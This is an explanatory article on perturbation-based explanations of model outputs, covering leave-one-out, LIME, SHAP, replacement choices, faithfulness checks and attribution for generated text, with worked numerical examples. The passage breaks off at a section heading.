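# Perturbation-based explanations for models that return discrete or generated answers

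## What is a perturbation-based explanation, and where do its numbers come from?

A perturbation-based explanation shows which parts of an input mattered for one answer of a machine-learning model. The method makes copies of the input with some parts deleted, masked or replaced, called perturbations, then runs the model on each copy and compares the outputs. Each part receives an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to the answer. The score is high if the output changes a lot when the part is missing, and near zero if the output stays the same. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on both a small decision tree and a commercial language model whose workings are secret.

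When the input is text, the parts are usually words. If a model labels a film review "positive", for example, someone may want to know which words produced that label. When the stakes are higher, an auditor would want to know whether the output depends on something irrelevant to the question. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a request for legal advice where the output depends on the person's name.

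*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) traces perturbation-based explanation to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 explained classifiers by comparing the prediction with and without a given feature. The idea has since grown into a large family of methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, and describes each by how it removes a part of the input, what model behaviour it measures, and how it combines the measurements into a score. The choice of what to measure is easy to overlook when the model returns probabilities, but it becomes the main difficulty when the model returns only an answer.

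### Leave-one-out

The simplest method in the family removes one word at a time. Write x for the text and f(x) for the model's output on it. The attribution score of word i is then

a(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes each word in turn and scores it by how much the model's probability falls. For example, a classifier might give the six-word review "A thin plot, but superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being "positive" (the figures are made up). Without "superb", the probability falls to 0.52, so that word scores +0.38. Without "thin", it rises to 0.96, so "thin", which counted against "positive", scores −0.06. Without "A", it stays at 0.90, so the score is zero. The explanation takes seven runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each word removed.

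The formula is still in everyday use. *AISA* (2026), which describes a safety assistant for highway construction, applies it unchanged, with f as the probability of the class that scored highest on the full text. That class has to stay fixed as words are removed and restored, or the subtraction could compare the probabilities of two different classes.

Other choices of f measure different things. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label rather than the predicted one. Its scores therefore show which words helped the model to be right. In a review labeled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scores −0.90 because removing it makes the correct label more likely. Within a single text,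 replacing probabilities with their logarithms changes the size of the scores but not the order of the words, because every subtraction starts from the same f(x) and the logarithm keeps larger numbers larger.

One can remove a word by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word, but *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that both can leave ungrammatical input. Some of the change in output may then come from the odd input rather than the missing word. Removing one word at a time can also understate the importance of words with similar meanings. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either one alone may change the output little, so both get low scores. In the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticize leave-one-out more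 generally for treating the parts of an input as independent. LIME and SHAP address this by removing several words at once, in many combinations.

These methods work with almost any f that returns a number. Covert and colleagues formalize this by basing each method on a function that assigns a real number to every subset of the parts that one might keep, called the value function here. Their framework can explain a class probability, a prediction error or the activity of a single unit in a network. If the model returns labels such as "positive", someone must first decide what number each label stands for, because the framework cannot subtract one label from another.

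### Where the number comes from

For most of the history of these methods the number was a class probability. The typical model in work on text is an encoder classifier, such as a fine-tuned version of BERT, which takes in a whole text and outputs a probability for each class. Internally the network first computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(k) is the logit of class k, then

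p(k) = exp(z(k)) / sum over all classes j of exp(z(j))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) calls the probability of that class the model's confidence and defines leave-one-out as the drop in confidence when a word is removed. Confidence is a graded score, meaning that it can change by small amounts, so it reflects a word's effect even when the prediction stays the same.

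Language models that write text use the same function, softmax, on a different set of classes. Their classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in the vocabulary, and the output is the probability that each token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

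Real vocabularies are much larger. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives 200,000 tokens for GPT-5 and concludes that a language model is just a classifier with very many classes. In its example, the most likely next token after the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.018, or 36%. Anyone with access to this value can delete words from the question and measure the change in probability.

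Ordinary classification fits this scheme too. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. These products soon become tiny, which is one reason people add log-probabilities instead.

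### From a distribution to an answer

A user normally sees none of this. At each step, the software around the model picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking the tokens is called decoding.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. In the toy case above, it takes "all" whether that token has a probability of 0.44 or 0.95. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes the greedy choice as a degenerate distribution, one with all its mass on a single token. The output therefore shows which token was most likely, but not how far ahead it was or which token came second.

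Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come out in about a third of all draws. A single draw reveals little about the distribution, since it may not even be the most likely token. Unlike repeated greedy runs, many random draws produce token frequencies that approach the probabilities.

Most systems sample with an extra setting, the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

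p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely token. In the toy case, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy. At T = 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Anyone who estimates probabilities by counting sampled answers is therefore estimating the temperature-adjusted distribution, and needs to know the temperature to interpret the counts.

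In principle, greedy decoding always returns the same text for the same prompt, but commercial services are less predictable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. They attributed this to the other requests that the hardware processes in the same batch, and to successive requests landing on different machines. When two tokens are nearly tied, such fluctuations could change the greedy choice. They also limit leave-one-out even when log-probabilities are available, because a difference no larger than the usual fluctuation can't be attributed to the removed word.

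### What the caller gets to see

A person's access to the model determines how much of the distribution they can see when they want an explanation. The table shows four cases, again with made-up outputs, for a model that judges the review "A thin plot, but superb acting".

| Access | What comes back |
|---|---|
| All token probabilities | "positive" 0.90, "negative" 0.07, and a value for every other token in the vocabulary |
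| Only the top few | "positive" 0.90, "negative" 0.07, "mixed" 0.01, and nothing about the rest |
| Sampled text | "Positive, mainly for the acting" on one call, "Mixed, leaning positive" on the next |
| One fixed label | "positive", on every call |

Anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machines can get its full probabilities. Commercial interfaces that return probabilities tend to list only the top 20 tokens, according to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026). That is often enough, but the token one needs may not be on the list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports an experiment similar to leave-one-out. Two GPT-4o models had to answer yes or no, once with the full context and once with the invalid parts removed, and the score was log P(yes) − log P(no) for the first token of the answer. With one of the three prompt wordings,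 the researchers had to drop five cases for the smaller model because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. Chauvin and colleagues partly solve this problem by assigning a missing token the lowest log-probability that the interface returned. A missing token cannot be more likely than the last one listed, so this value is an upper limit, and the true value may be far lower.

The two lower rows of the table contain no probabilities. Most people get sampled text from a chatbot, and access through an interface that returns generated text but no token probabilities is called text-only access. Sampled answers vary from call to call even without a perturbation, so Rauba and colleagues argue that one has to compare whole distributions of answers, not just two single answers. Repeated sampling can also stand in for missing probabilities, though *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves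 and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that this is less efficient than reading them off in a single pass.

The simplest output is a hard label, the name of a class with no probability attached. A content filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" produces hard labels, as does a language model whose software always picks the most likely of a few permitted answers. We can still use the leave-one-out formula by assigning numbers to the labels, such as 1 for the original label and 0 for any other. As *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* observes, the results then reflect only changes in the most likely token.

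### Two meanings of "discrete", and why gradients do not help

The word "discrete" is common in this literature and can describe either a model's input or its output. Text is a discrete input because it consists of separate words. Li and colleagues call their method discrete in this sense, because it removes whole words instead of making small changes to numbers. Rauba and colleagues explain that a token therefore cannot change by an infinitesimal amount, and that the smallest possible step is to swap it for its nearest neighbour. This is true of every model that takes text, but leave-one-out still works well enough, because deleting a whole word from a review can change a probability only slightly, for example from 0.90 to 0.89.

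An output is discrete when it is a label or a piece of text instead of a quantity. A model can have discrete output whether or not its input is discrete. A fine-tuned BERT takes discrete input and returns graded output, while an image classifier that returns only the word "cat" takes graded input and returns discrete output. Perturbation methods have trouble with discrete output, not discrete input.

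Gradient methods, the other standard tool for this job, require access to the inside of the model. They take the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input, which is the rate at which f changes when that input changes very slightly. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for such explanations, describes gradients as the limit of infinitesimal perturbations. Gradients work on text because a network converts each token into a list of real numbers, which can change slightly. But this conversion happens inside the model, and an interface accepts only text, so a user can't slightly change the numbers that represent a word such as "superb". *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that proprietary interfaces give no access to gradients or to attention weights, the internal quantities that some other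 explanation methods use.

Even with full access to a model, a gradient is useful only if the output changes gradually. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) define an explanation as the gradient of a class probability and note that it is zero wherever that probability is flat. A hard label is flat everywhere except at the boundary between two classes. For classifiers that give only labels, they proposed having the classifier label as many points as necessary, fitting a second classifier with smooth probabilities to those labels, and differentiating the second one. They tried this on iris flowers, each described by four measurements, and warned that fitting the second classifier takes care when there are many dimensions, as there are in a paragraph of English.

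## How do these methods work on an encoder classifier?

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all use an encoder classifier's class probabilities. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the resulting probabilities into scores.

A small invented classifier shows the differences. Its input is a review that may contain three words, "great", "moving" and "slow", and it computes

p(positive) = sigmoid(−1 + 2.5 great + 2 moving − 0.5 slow)

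Each word counts as 1 if it is in the text and 0 if it isn't. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns any number into a probability, and softmax reduces to it when there are two classes. A real encoder passes the text through many layers, so the effect of a word can depend on its neighbours and the model's formula doesn't fit on one line. But three words have only eight subsets, so we can list every output the explanation methods could measure.

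| Words kept | Sum inside the sigmoid | p(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| great, moving, slow | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| great, moving | 3.5 | 0.971 |
| great, slow | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| moving, slow | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| great | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| moving | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| slow | −1.5 | 0.182 |
| none | −1.0 | 0.269 |

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out uses the full text and the three texts with one word missing, which are four of the eight rows. Removing "great" lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.622, so "great" scores 0.330 (the scores come from unrounded probabilities). "Moving" scores 0.222 and "slow" scores −0.018. For a text of n words, the method takes n + 1 model calls.

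These three scores add up to 0.534, but removing all three words lowers the probability by 0.684. The totals differ because the sigmoid curve is nearly flat close to 1. "Great" adds 0.549 to the probability for an empty text, but only 0.330 for a text that already contains the other two words. The sum inside the sigmoid has no such gap, since "great" adds 2.5 to it in every row. Some of the disagreement between explanation methods therefore comes from measuring in probabilities, where a word's effect depends on how close the probability already is to 0 or 1.

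Li and colleagues, who worked with recurrent networks before BERT, use relative log-likelihood scores, which are on another scale. If "positive" is the correct label in the example, removing "great" raises the negative log-likelihood from 0.049 to 0.474. The increase is 8.8 times the original value, so "great" scores 8.8, "moving" 5.4 and "slow" −0.39. Scores can become very large because the original value is close to zero whenever the model is confident. Li and colleagues report a score of 104 for "masterpiece" in one of their networks.

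They also compared networks by averaging each word's scores over all test sentences containing it. "Greatest" averaged 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network. They suggest that the LSTM's gates, which control how information flows from word to word, help it focus on sentiment. That may be right, but the scores are divided by a number that is smaller for a more confident network, so the comparison partly reflects confidence.

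### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one if we only look at inputs close to the text in question. LIME therefore fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on many perturbed copies of that text, and the coefficients of the linear model become the attribution scores. It has four steps:

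1. Choose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. Write each choice as a mask z, a list with a 1 for every word kept and a 0 for every word removed.
2. Run the classifier on each masked copy and record its probability f(z).
3. Give each copy a proximity weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original text x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, D can be the cosine distance, which depends on the share of words the two have in common.
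4. Find the linear model g(z) = w(0) + w(1)z(1) + … + w(n)z(n) that minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all copies.

LIME limits the explanation to K words so that a person can understand it. It picks these words with lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model using only those words.

In the three-word example we can use each of the eight subsets once instead of sampling. With σ = 0.25, a copy with one word missing gets a weight of 0.58, a copy with two words missing gets 0.06, and the empty text gets almost zero. The fitted scores are 0.343 for "great", 0.236 for "moving" and −0.031 for "slow", close to the leave-one-out scores. If all eight copies are weighted equally, the scores become 0.417, 0.319 and −0.075. Both sets are valid, but they describe the model at different distances from the text, and the user has to choose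 how much each distance counts by setting σ.

The number of model calls equals the number of copies, N, whatever the length of the text. In one timing test with N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

In LIME's best-known text example, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word came from the message headers, so the high accuracy was weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on other text.

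A linear model can't represent a word that helps in one context and hurts in another. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is very non-linear even close to the original text. They recommend measuring how well g matches f on the sampled copies and showing the user the result. Their definition also allows f to be a yes-or-no indicator rather than a probability, which creates other problems.

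### SHAP

Leave-one-out measures what a word adds when every other word is already there. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages what it adds over all orders in which the words could arrive. If M is the number of words and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are kept, the Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = sum over all subsets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

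The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. Three words can be added in six orders. "Great" adds 0.549 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.330 in the two where it comes last. In the other two it comes second, adding 0.240 after "moving" and 0.549 after "slow". Its average over the six orders is 0.424. The same calculation gives 0.327 for "moving" and −0.067 for "slow". The three values sum to 0.684, which equals the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one.

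In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy. They consider all explanations that score each part and add up the scores, including LIME's, and require two more properties. A part missing from the original input must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Shapley values are the only scores of this kind with all three properties. LIME's scores generally lack at least one because its weights come from a rule of thumb.

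The proof establishes how to divide the 0.684 among the words, but f(S) still has to be defined for inputs with missing words, because most models can't process incomplete inputs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines f(S) as the model's expected output given only the words in S. In practice, this expectation has to be approximated, either by averaging the output over other values for the missing words or by replacing them with a neutral value.

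The other difficulty is cost. An exact calculation needs every subset, which means 8 model calls for three words and 1,048,576 for twenty. KernelSHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee propose for any type of model, gets around this by treating the problem as a regression like LIME's. It fits the same linear model by the same squared error, without the limit on the number of words, and replaces the proximity weight with

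π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

Here k is the number of words kept, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of M. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The formula divides by zero for the full text and the empty text, so their weights are infinite. The linear model must therefore match the classifier exactly on those two texts, so the word scores sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs on them.

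With three words, KernelSHAP gives each of the other six subsets a weight of 1/3. With six words, a copy that keeps or loses only one word has a weight of 1/6, while a copy that keeps three has a weight of 1/36. KernelSHAP gives more weight to copies that keep very few or nearly all of the words because a word's effect is easiest to see when it is nearly alone or nearly the only one missing. LIME's proximity weight, by contrast, always falls as more words are removed.

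For longer texts, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows two ways to sample them. One draws masks in proportion to the weights, and the other decides whether to keep each word by a fair coin flip and applies the weights afterwards. Coin flips work poorly for long texts because almost every mask keeps about half the words, so the copies with the highest weights rarely come up. For the same number of model calls, regression also gives more accurate estimates than the older approach of averaging over randomly drawn orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two on a decision tree with 10 features and another that used 3 of 100, and regression was much more accurate on both.

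| Method | great | moving | slow | Model calls for n words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.330 | 0.222 | −0.018 | n + 1 |
| LIME (σ = 0.25) | 0.343 | 0.236 | −0.031 | N, chosen by the user |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.424 | 0.327 | −0.067 | 2 to the power n |
| KernelSHAP with all subsets | 0.424 | 0.327 | −0.067 | 2 to the power n |
| KernelSHAP with sampled subsets | close to 0.424 | close to 0.327 | close to −0.067 | N, chosen by the user |

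All the methods rank the words in the same order in this example. On real text, their rankings often differ because words interact in ways the example leaves out.

### What to put in place of a removed word

The invented classifier represents a missing word as a zero. With a real encoder, we have to choose what input to give the model when a word is missing, and that choice changes f(S) for every method above.

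Deletion removes a word and closes the gap, so "a great film" becomes "a film". *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) describes deletion as the mainstream approach. Deletion works with any model, but it changes the position of every later word.

Masking replaces a word with a special token, written [MASK], which keeps the word's position in the text. This suits BERT and RoBERTa because their developers pretrained them to predict tokens hidden behind [MASK] from the surrounding text. The models therefore learned to process [MASK] as a placeholder for an unknown word. A model without that training won't necessarily treat the token as neutral.

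A third option is to fill the gap with words that could plausibly stand there. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses BERT to propose them and takes a weighted average of the classifier's outputs:

p(y | x without i) = sum over candidate words v of p(y | x with v in place of i) × p(v | x without i)

Suppose that BERT offers only two replacements for "great", "good" with a probability of 0.6 and "bad" with 0.4, and that the classifier gives the two new texts 0.92 and 0.30 for "positive". The weighted average is 0.672, so "great" scores 0.953 − 0.672 = 0.281. This average approximates SHAP's expected output given the remaining words. The score measures how much "great" matters compared with the words that might have been there, whereas deletion compares it with no word at all. The method needs one classifier call per candidate for every word, so it skips candidates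 below a probability threshold.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested these options directly in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, one for film review sentiment (SST-2) and one for logical relations between sentences (SNLI). They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared accuracy under five replacements. Besides the three above, they tried setting the token's internal vector to zero and changing the model's attention mask so that the removed token doesn't affect the others. Because the same tokens were removed each time, they reasoned that any difference in accuracy must come from how strange the replacement is to the model.

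The [MASK] token and the attention mask did best, and the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 points. Deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask with RoBERTa on film reviews, and zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than [MASK] with BERT. Filling in plausible words, which should produce the most natural text, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

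That last result needs careful interpretation, because a language model filling in "a [MASK] film" can easily supply "terrible". Accuracy then falls because the sentence's meaning has changed, even though the replacement may look natural. The test is more convincing as a comparison of [MASK] with deletion, because neither adds sentiment.

### How to check an explanation

Different methods and replacements give different scores, so researchers need a way to tell which explanation is more faithful, meaning closer to what determined the output. They can't look up the true scores for a real network, so the usual checks use more perturbations. If an explanation is faithful, removing the words it marks as important should change the output.

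DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, gave two of these checks their standard form. Let r be the set of words that an explanation selects and f the probability of the class predicted for the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the important words should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since the important words alone should support the same prediction. In the three-word example, "great" has a comprehensiveness of 0.330 and a sufficiency of 0.135. For "great" and "moving" together, the values are 0.770 and −0.018. The negative value means that the model is slightly more confident without "slow".

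Most methods score every word instead of selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens by score, select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. They compared LIME with gradients, attention weights and random scores. On film reviews, using a BERT model with a recurrent layer on top, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME's lead over gradients was larger on a version of SNLI, at 0.437 to 0.180. In the film reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the words human annotators had marked, so an explanation can match human annotations better and still be less faithful.

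LIME has an advantage in a comparison based on comprehensiveness, because both LIME and comprehensiveness evaluate words by removing them. The comprehensiveness of a single word is its leave-one-out score, so no other method can pick a better first word than leave-one-out.

Two further checks count decision flips, changes of the predicted label after a perturbation. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) used flips to test attention weights, comparing how often the label changed when the largest weight was set to zero and when a random one was. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) removed the words themselves and reported two numbers. The first is the share of texts whose label changes when the top-ranked word goes. If m(x) is the predicted label and t(x) the top-ranked word in x, then

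flip rate = (1/N) × sum over N texts of 1[m(x without t(x)) ≠ m(x)]

The bracket counts 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. The second number is the fraction of words one must remove, in order of importance, before the label changes:

flip fraction = smallest k such that m(x without its top k words) ≠ m(x), divided by the length of x

and the result is averaged over all texts. A faithful explanation should have a high flip rate and a low flip fraction. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents both in this form.

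With a threshold of 0.5, removing "great" from the example leaves the prediction positive, so this text adds nothing to the flip rate. Removing "moving" as well lowers the probability to 0.182 and flips the label, so the flip fraction is 2/3. If an explanation wrongly ranked "slow" first and "great" second, all three words would have to be removed to flip the label, giving a fraction of 1. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) points out that the flip rate assumes an explanation is faithful only if removing its top word alone can change the label. No single word can do that in this example, so even a perfect explanation would be counted as unfaithful.

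Li and colleagues had searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, without starting from any scores. Trying every combination is impossible for long texts, so they trained a second model to choose the words. Whenever the label changed, that model received a reward of 1 divided by the number of words removed. On hotel reviews, it picked out phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service, though for one of the two networks it also removed passages about other aspects.

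All four checks remove or keep each word entirely and treat all selected words as equally important, a weakness that *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes. Leave-one-out and Shapley values get the same result on every check because only the ranking counts and they rank the three example words identically, although one gives "slow" −0.018 and the other −0.067. The flip measures need only labels, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on fine differences in probability. When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for probabilities in 2023, they found the answers too coarse for such differences to be meaningful.

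### Confident answers to nonsense

Every method so far assumes that the classifier's probability is still meaningful when most of the text has been removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* by removing the unimportant words instead of the important ones. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the word with the lowest importance, recomputes the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end ought to be the ones the model needs. To save model calls, they estimated importance from gradients, which they say selected the same words as removing each one.

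The experiments covered three tasks, using networks from before BERT: questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), SNLI, and questions about images. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A beam search, which tries several removals at each step, reduced the average length to 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on image questions, with little loss of confidence overall.

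Unlike the model, people did much worse with the reduced inputs. The researchers took 200 correctly classified examples per task and showed the original inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. On SQuAD, workers scored 80.58 with the original inputs and 31.72 with the reduced ones. On image questions, they scored 76.11 and 40.60. When asked to choose between a reduced input and one cut to the same length by removing words at random, workers split almost evenly.

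This undermines sufficiency in particular. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which would make it an excellent explanation. The word is enough for the model, but it is wrong to assume that such a word also tells us something about how the model reads the full question.

A related problem is that a set of leave-one-out scores describes one exact wording and may not hold after a small edit. In another SQuAD question, about a company that won a free advertisement, the researchers removed one unimportant word at a time and recalculated the scores. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, even though the answer hadn't changed and the two texts differed only by a word scored as unimportant.

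Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a classifier for assigning high probabilities to correct labels and never includes inputs that deserve no label. To address this, they trained the models further to assign high likelihood to the correct labels on normal examples and to spread probability evenly over the classes (high entropy) on the reduced ones. Average length after reduction rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD but only from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI, and accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The crowd workers' score on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below the 80.58 for full questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not help, so the training has to include the specific nonsensical inputs that the model labels with confidence.

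### Inputs unlike the training data

Overconfidence on fragments is part of the wider problem that most perturbed texts are out-of-distribution, meaning they look unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues argue that, for a single trained model, removing a word did cause any change in output that followed. They reject the usual worry that the odd input caused the change instead, and argue that a model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model.

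Their own objection concerns people's expectation that scores show what the model learned from its data to treat as evidence. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by masking. Every perturbed input is a lone [MASK], so every score subtracts the same number, f([MASK]). The fine-tuning data never contained that input, so the number depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Pretraining with masks exposes BERT to the token, but it doesn't teach the classifier which label a masked review should get.

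A deletion score can help an auditor predict how this particular model will react when a word is deleted, including any effects of chance in its training. The score is less useful for claiming that the model "relies on" the word, because a second training run on the same data might give a different score.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which includes perturbed inputs in the training data. Each training batch contains a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

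Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about shortened texts, whereas Counterfactual Training trains models to label them. The two methods should have a similar effect when the remaining words carry no information, because the same fragment will turn up with different labels and a model that sees enough of them should learn to spread its probabilities. When a fragment does carry information, a model trained to label it can use that information. Counterfactual Training is therefore the more principled of the two, though the researchers concede that they can't guarantee it removes the influence of the random start.

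They also measured how much perturbed inputs distort the checks by being unusual. Besides testing LIME and similar methods, they searched directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Every method got about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. On SNLI with ordinary training, LIME had a sufficiency of 20.0 points and random search had −1.5, where lower is better. The best method, which starts from ten random sets and improves each one by small changes, reached −1.7.

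After Counterfactual Training, the same search scored only 14.2 on SNLI, and comprehensiveness under random search worsened on every dataset, by up to 24.2 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are easier to "explain" by these measures because odd inputs can push their confidence close to 1 or 0. A good result on an ordinary model may therefore mean that the search has found a fragment like "did". They argue that such results are not a reason to prefer ordinary training.

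Both remedies require retraining, so only someone who can train the classifier can use them. Anyone who explains a finished model through its probabilities has to accept how it behaves on text with words removed or replaced. At most, they can choose a replacement that the model handles well, remove few words at a time, and compare the scores with those from random rankings.

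## How are the methods applied to generated text when token probabilities can be read?

A classifier has the same classes for every input, so it returns a probability for a class such as "positive" no matter which words we remove. A language model that writes free text may give a different answer each time the prompt changes, so it has no fixed class whose probability we can measure.

The standard solution is to let the model answer the full prompt once and then treat that answer as the class. After each perturbation, the method gives the model the changed prompt followed by the original answer, and reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. The model writes nothing new in this step, which goes by the name of teacher forcing. If x is the prompt and the answer R consists of the tokens r(1) to r(T), then

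log p(R | x) = sum over t from 1 to T of log p(r(t) | x, r(1), …, r(t−1))

This sum takes the place of f in the earlier methods. Leave-one-out becomes

a(i) = log p(R | x) − log p(R | x without i)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this formula, with a sentence or paragraph as part i. A score of 0.69 means that the answer is twice as likely with the part as without it, and 2.30 means ten times as likely.

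Dividing the sum by T gives an average log-probability per token. For a single answer, this divides every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The average is mainly useful for comparing answers of different lengths, because longer texts almost always have lower total log-probabilities.

If the answer is one token long, such as "positive", the sum has a single term and the method is ordinary leave-one-out on a classifier.

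### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt is "Mia moved from Lyon to Oslo. Where does she live now? Answer briefly." and the model answers "In Oslo". The probabilities below are invented, and each word of the answer counts as one token.

| Prompt | p("In") | p("Oslo" after "In") | Log-probability of "In Oslo" | Score of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.80 | |
| Without "to Oslo" | 0.50 | 0.02 | −4.61 | 3.81 |
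| Without "Answer briefly." | 0.05 | 0.90 | −3.10 | 2.30 |

The high score of "to Oslo" makes sense because the model can't find the city without it. "Answer briefly." also scores 2.30, although it has nothing to do with where Mia lives. Without that instruction, the model would probably write "She lives in Oslo now", which means the same but starts with a different token.

A score based on token probabilities explains the probability of one wording. That probability can fall tenfold while the meaning of the answer stays the same, because the model has shifted probability to paraphrases. Long answers have many more paraphrases, and a part of the prompt can get a high score by influencing tone, length or format. Explaining the meaning would require adding up the probabilities of all texts with that meaning, which are too many to list. Another approach is to compare the meanings of generated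 answers, which also works without token probabilities.

### Separate scores for each output token

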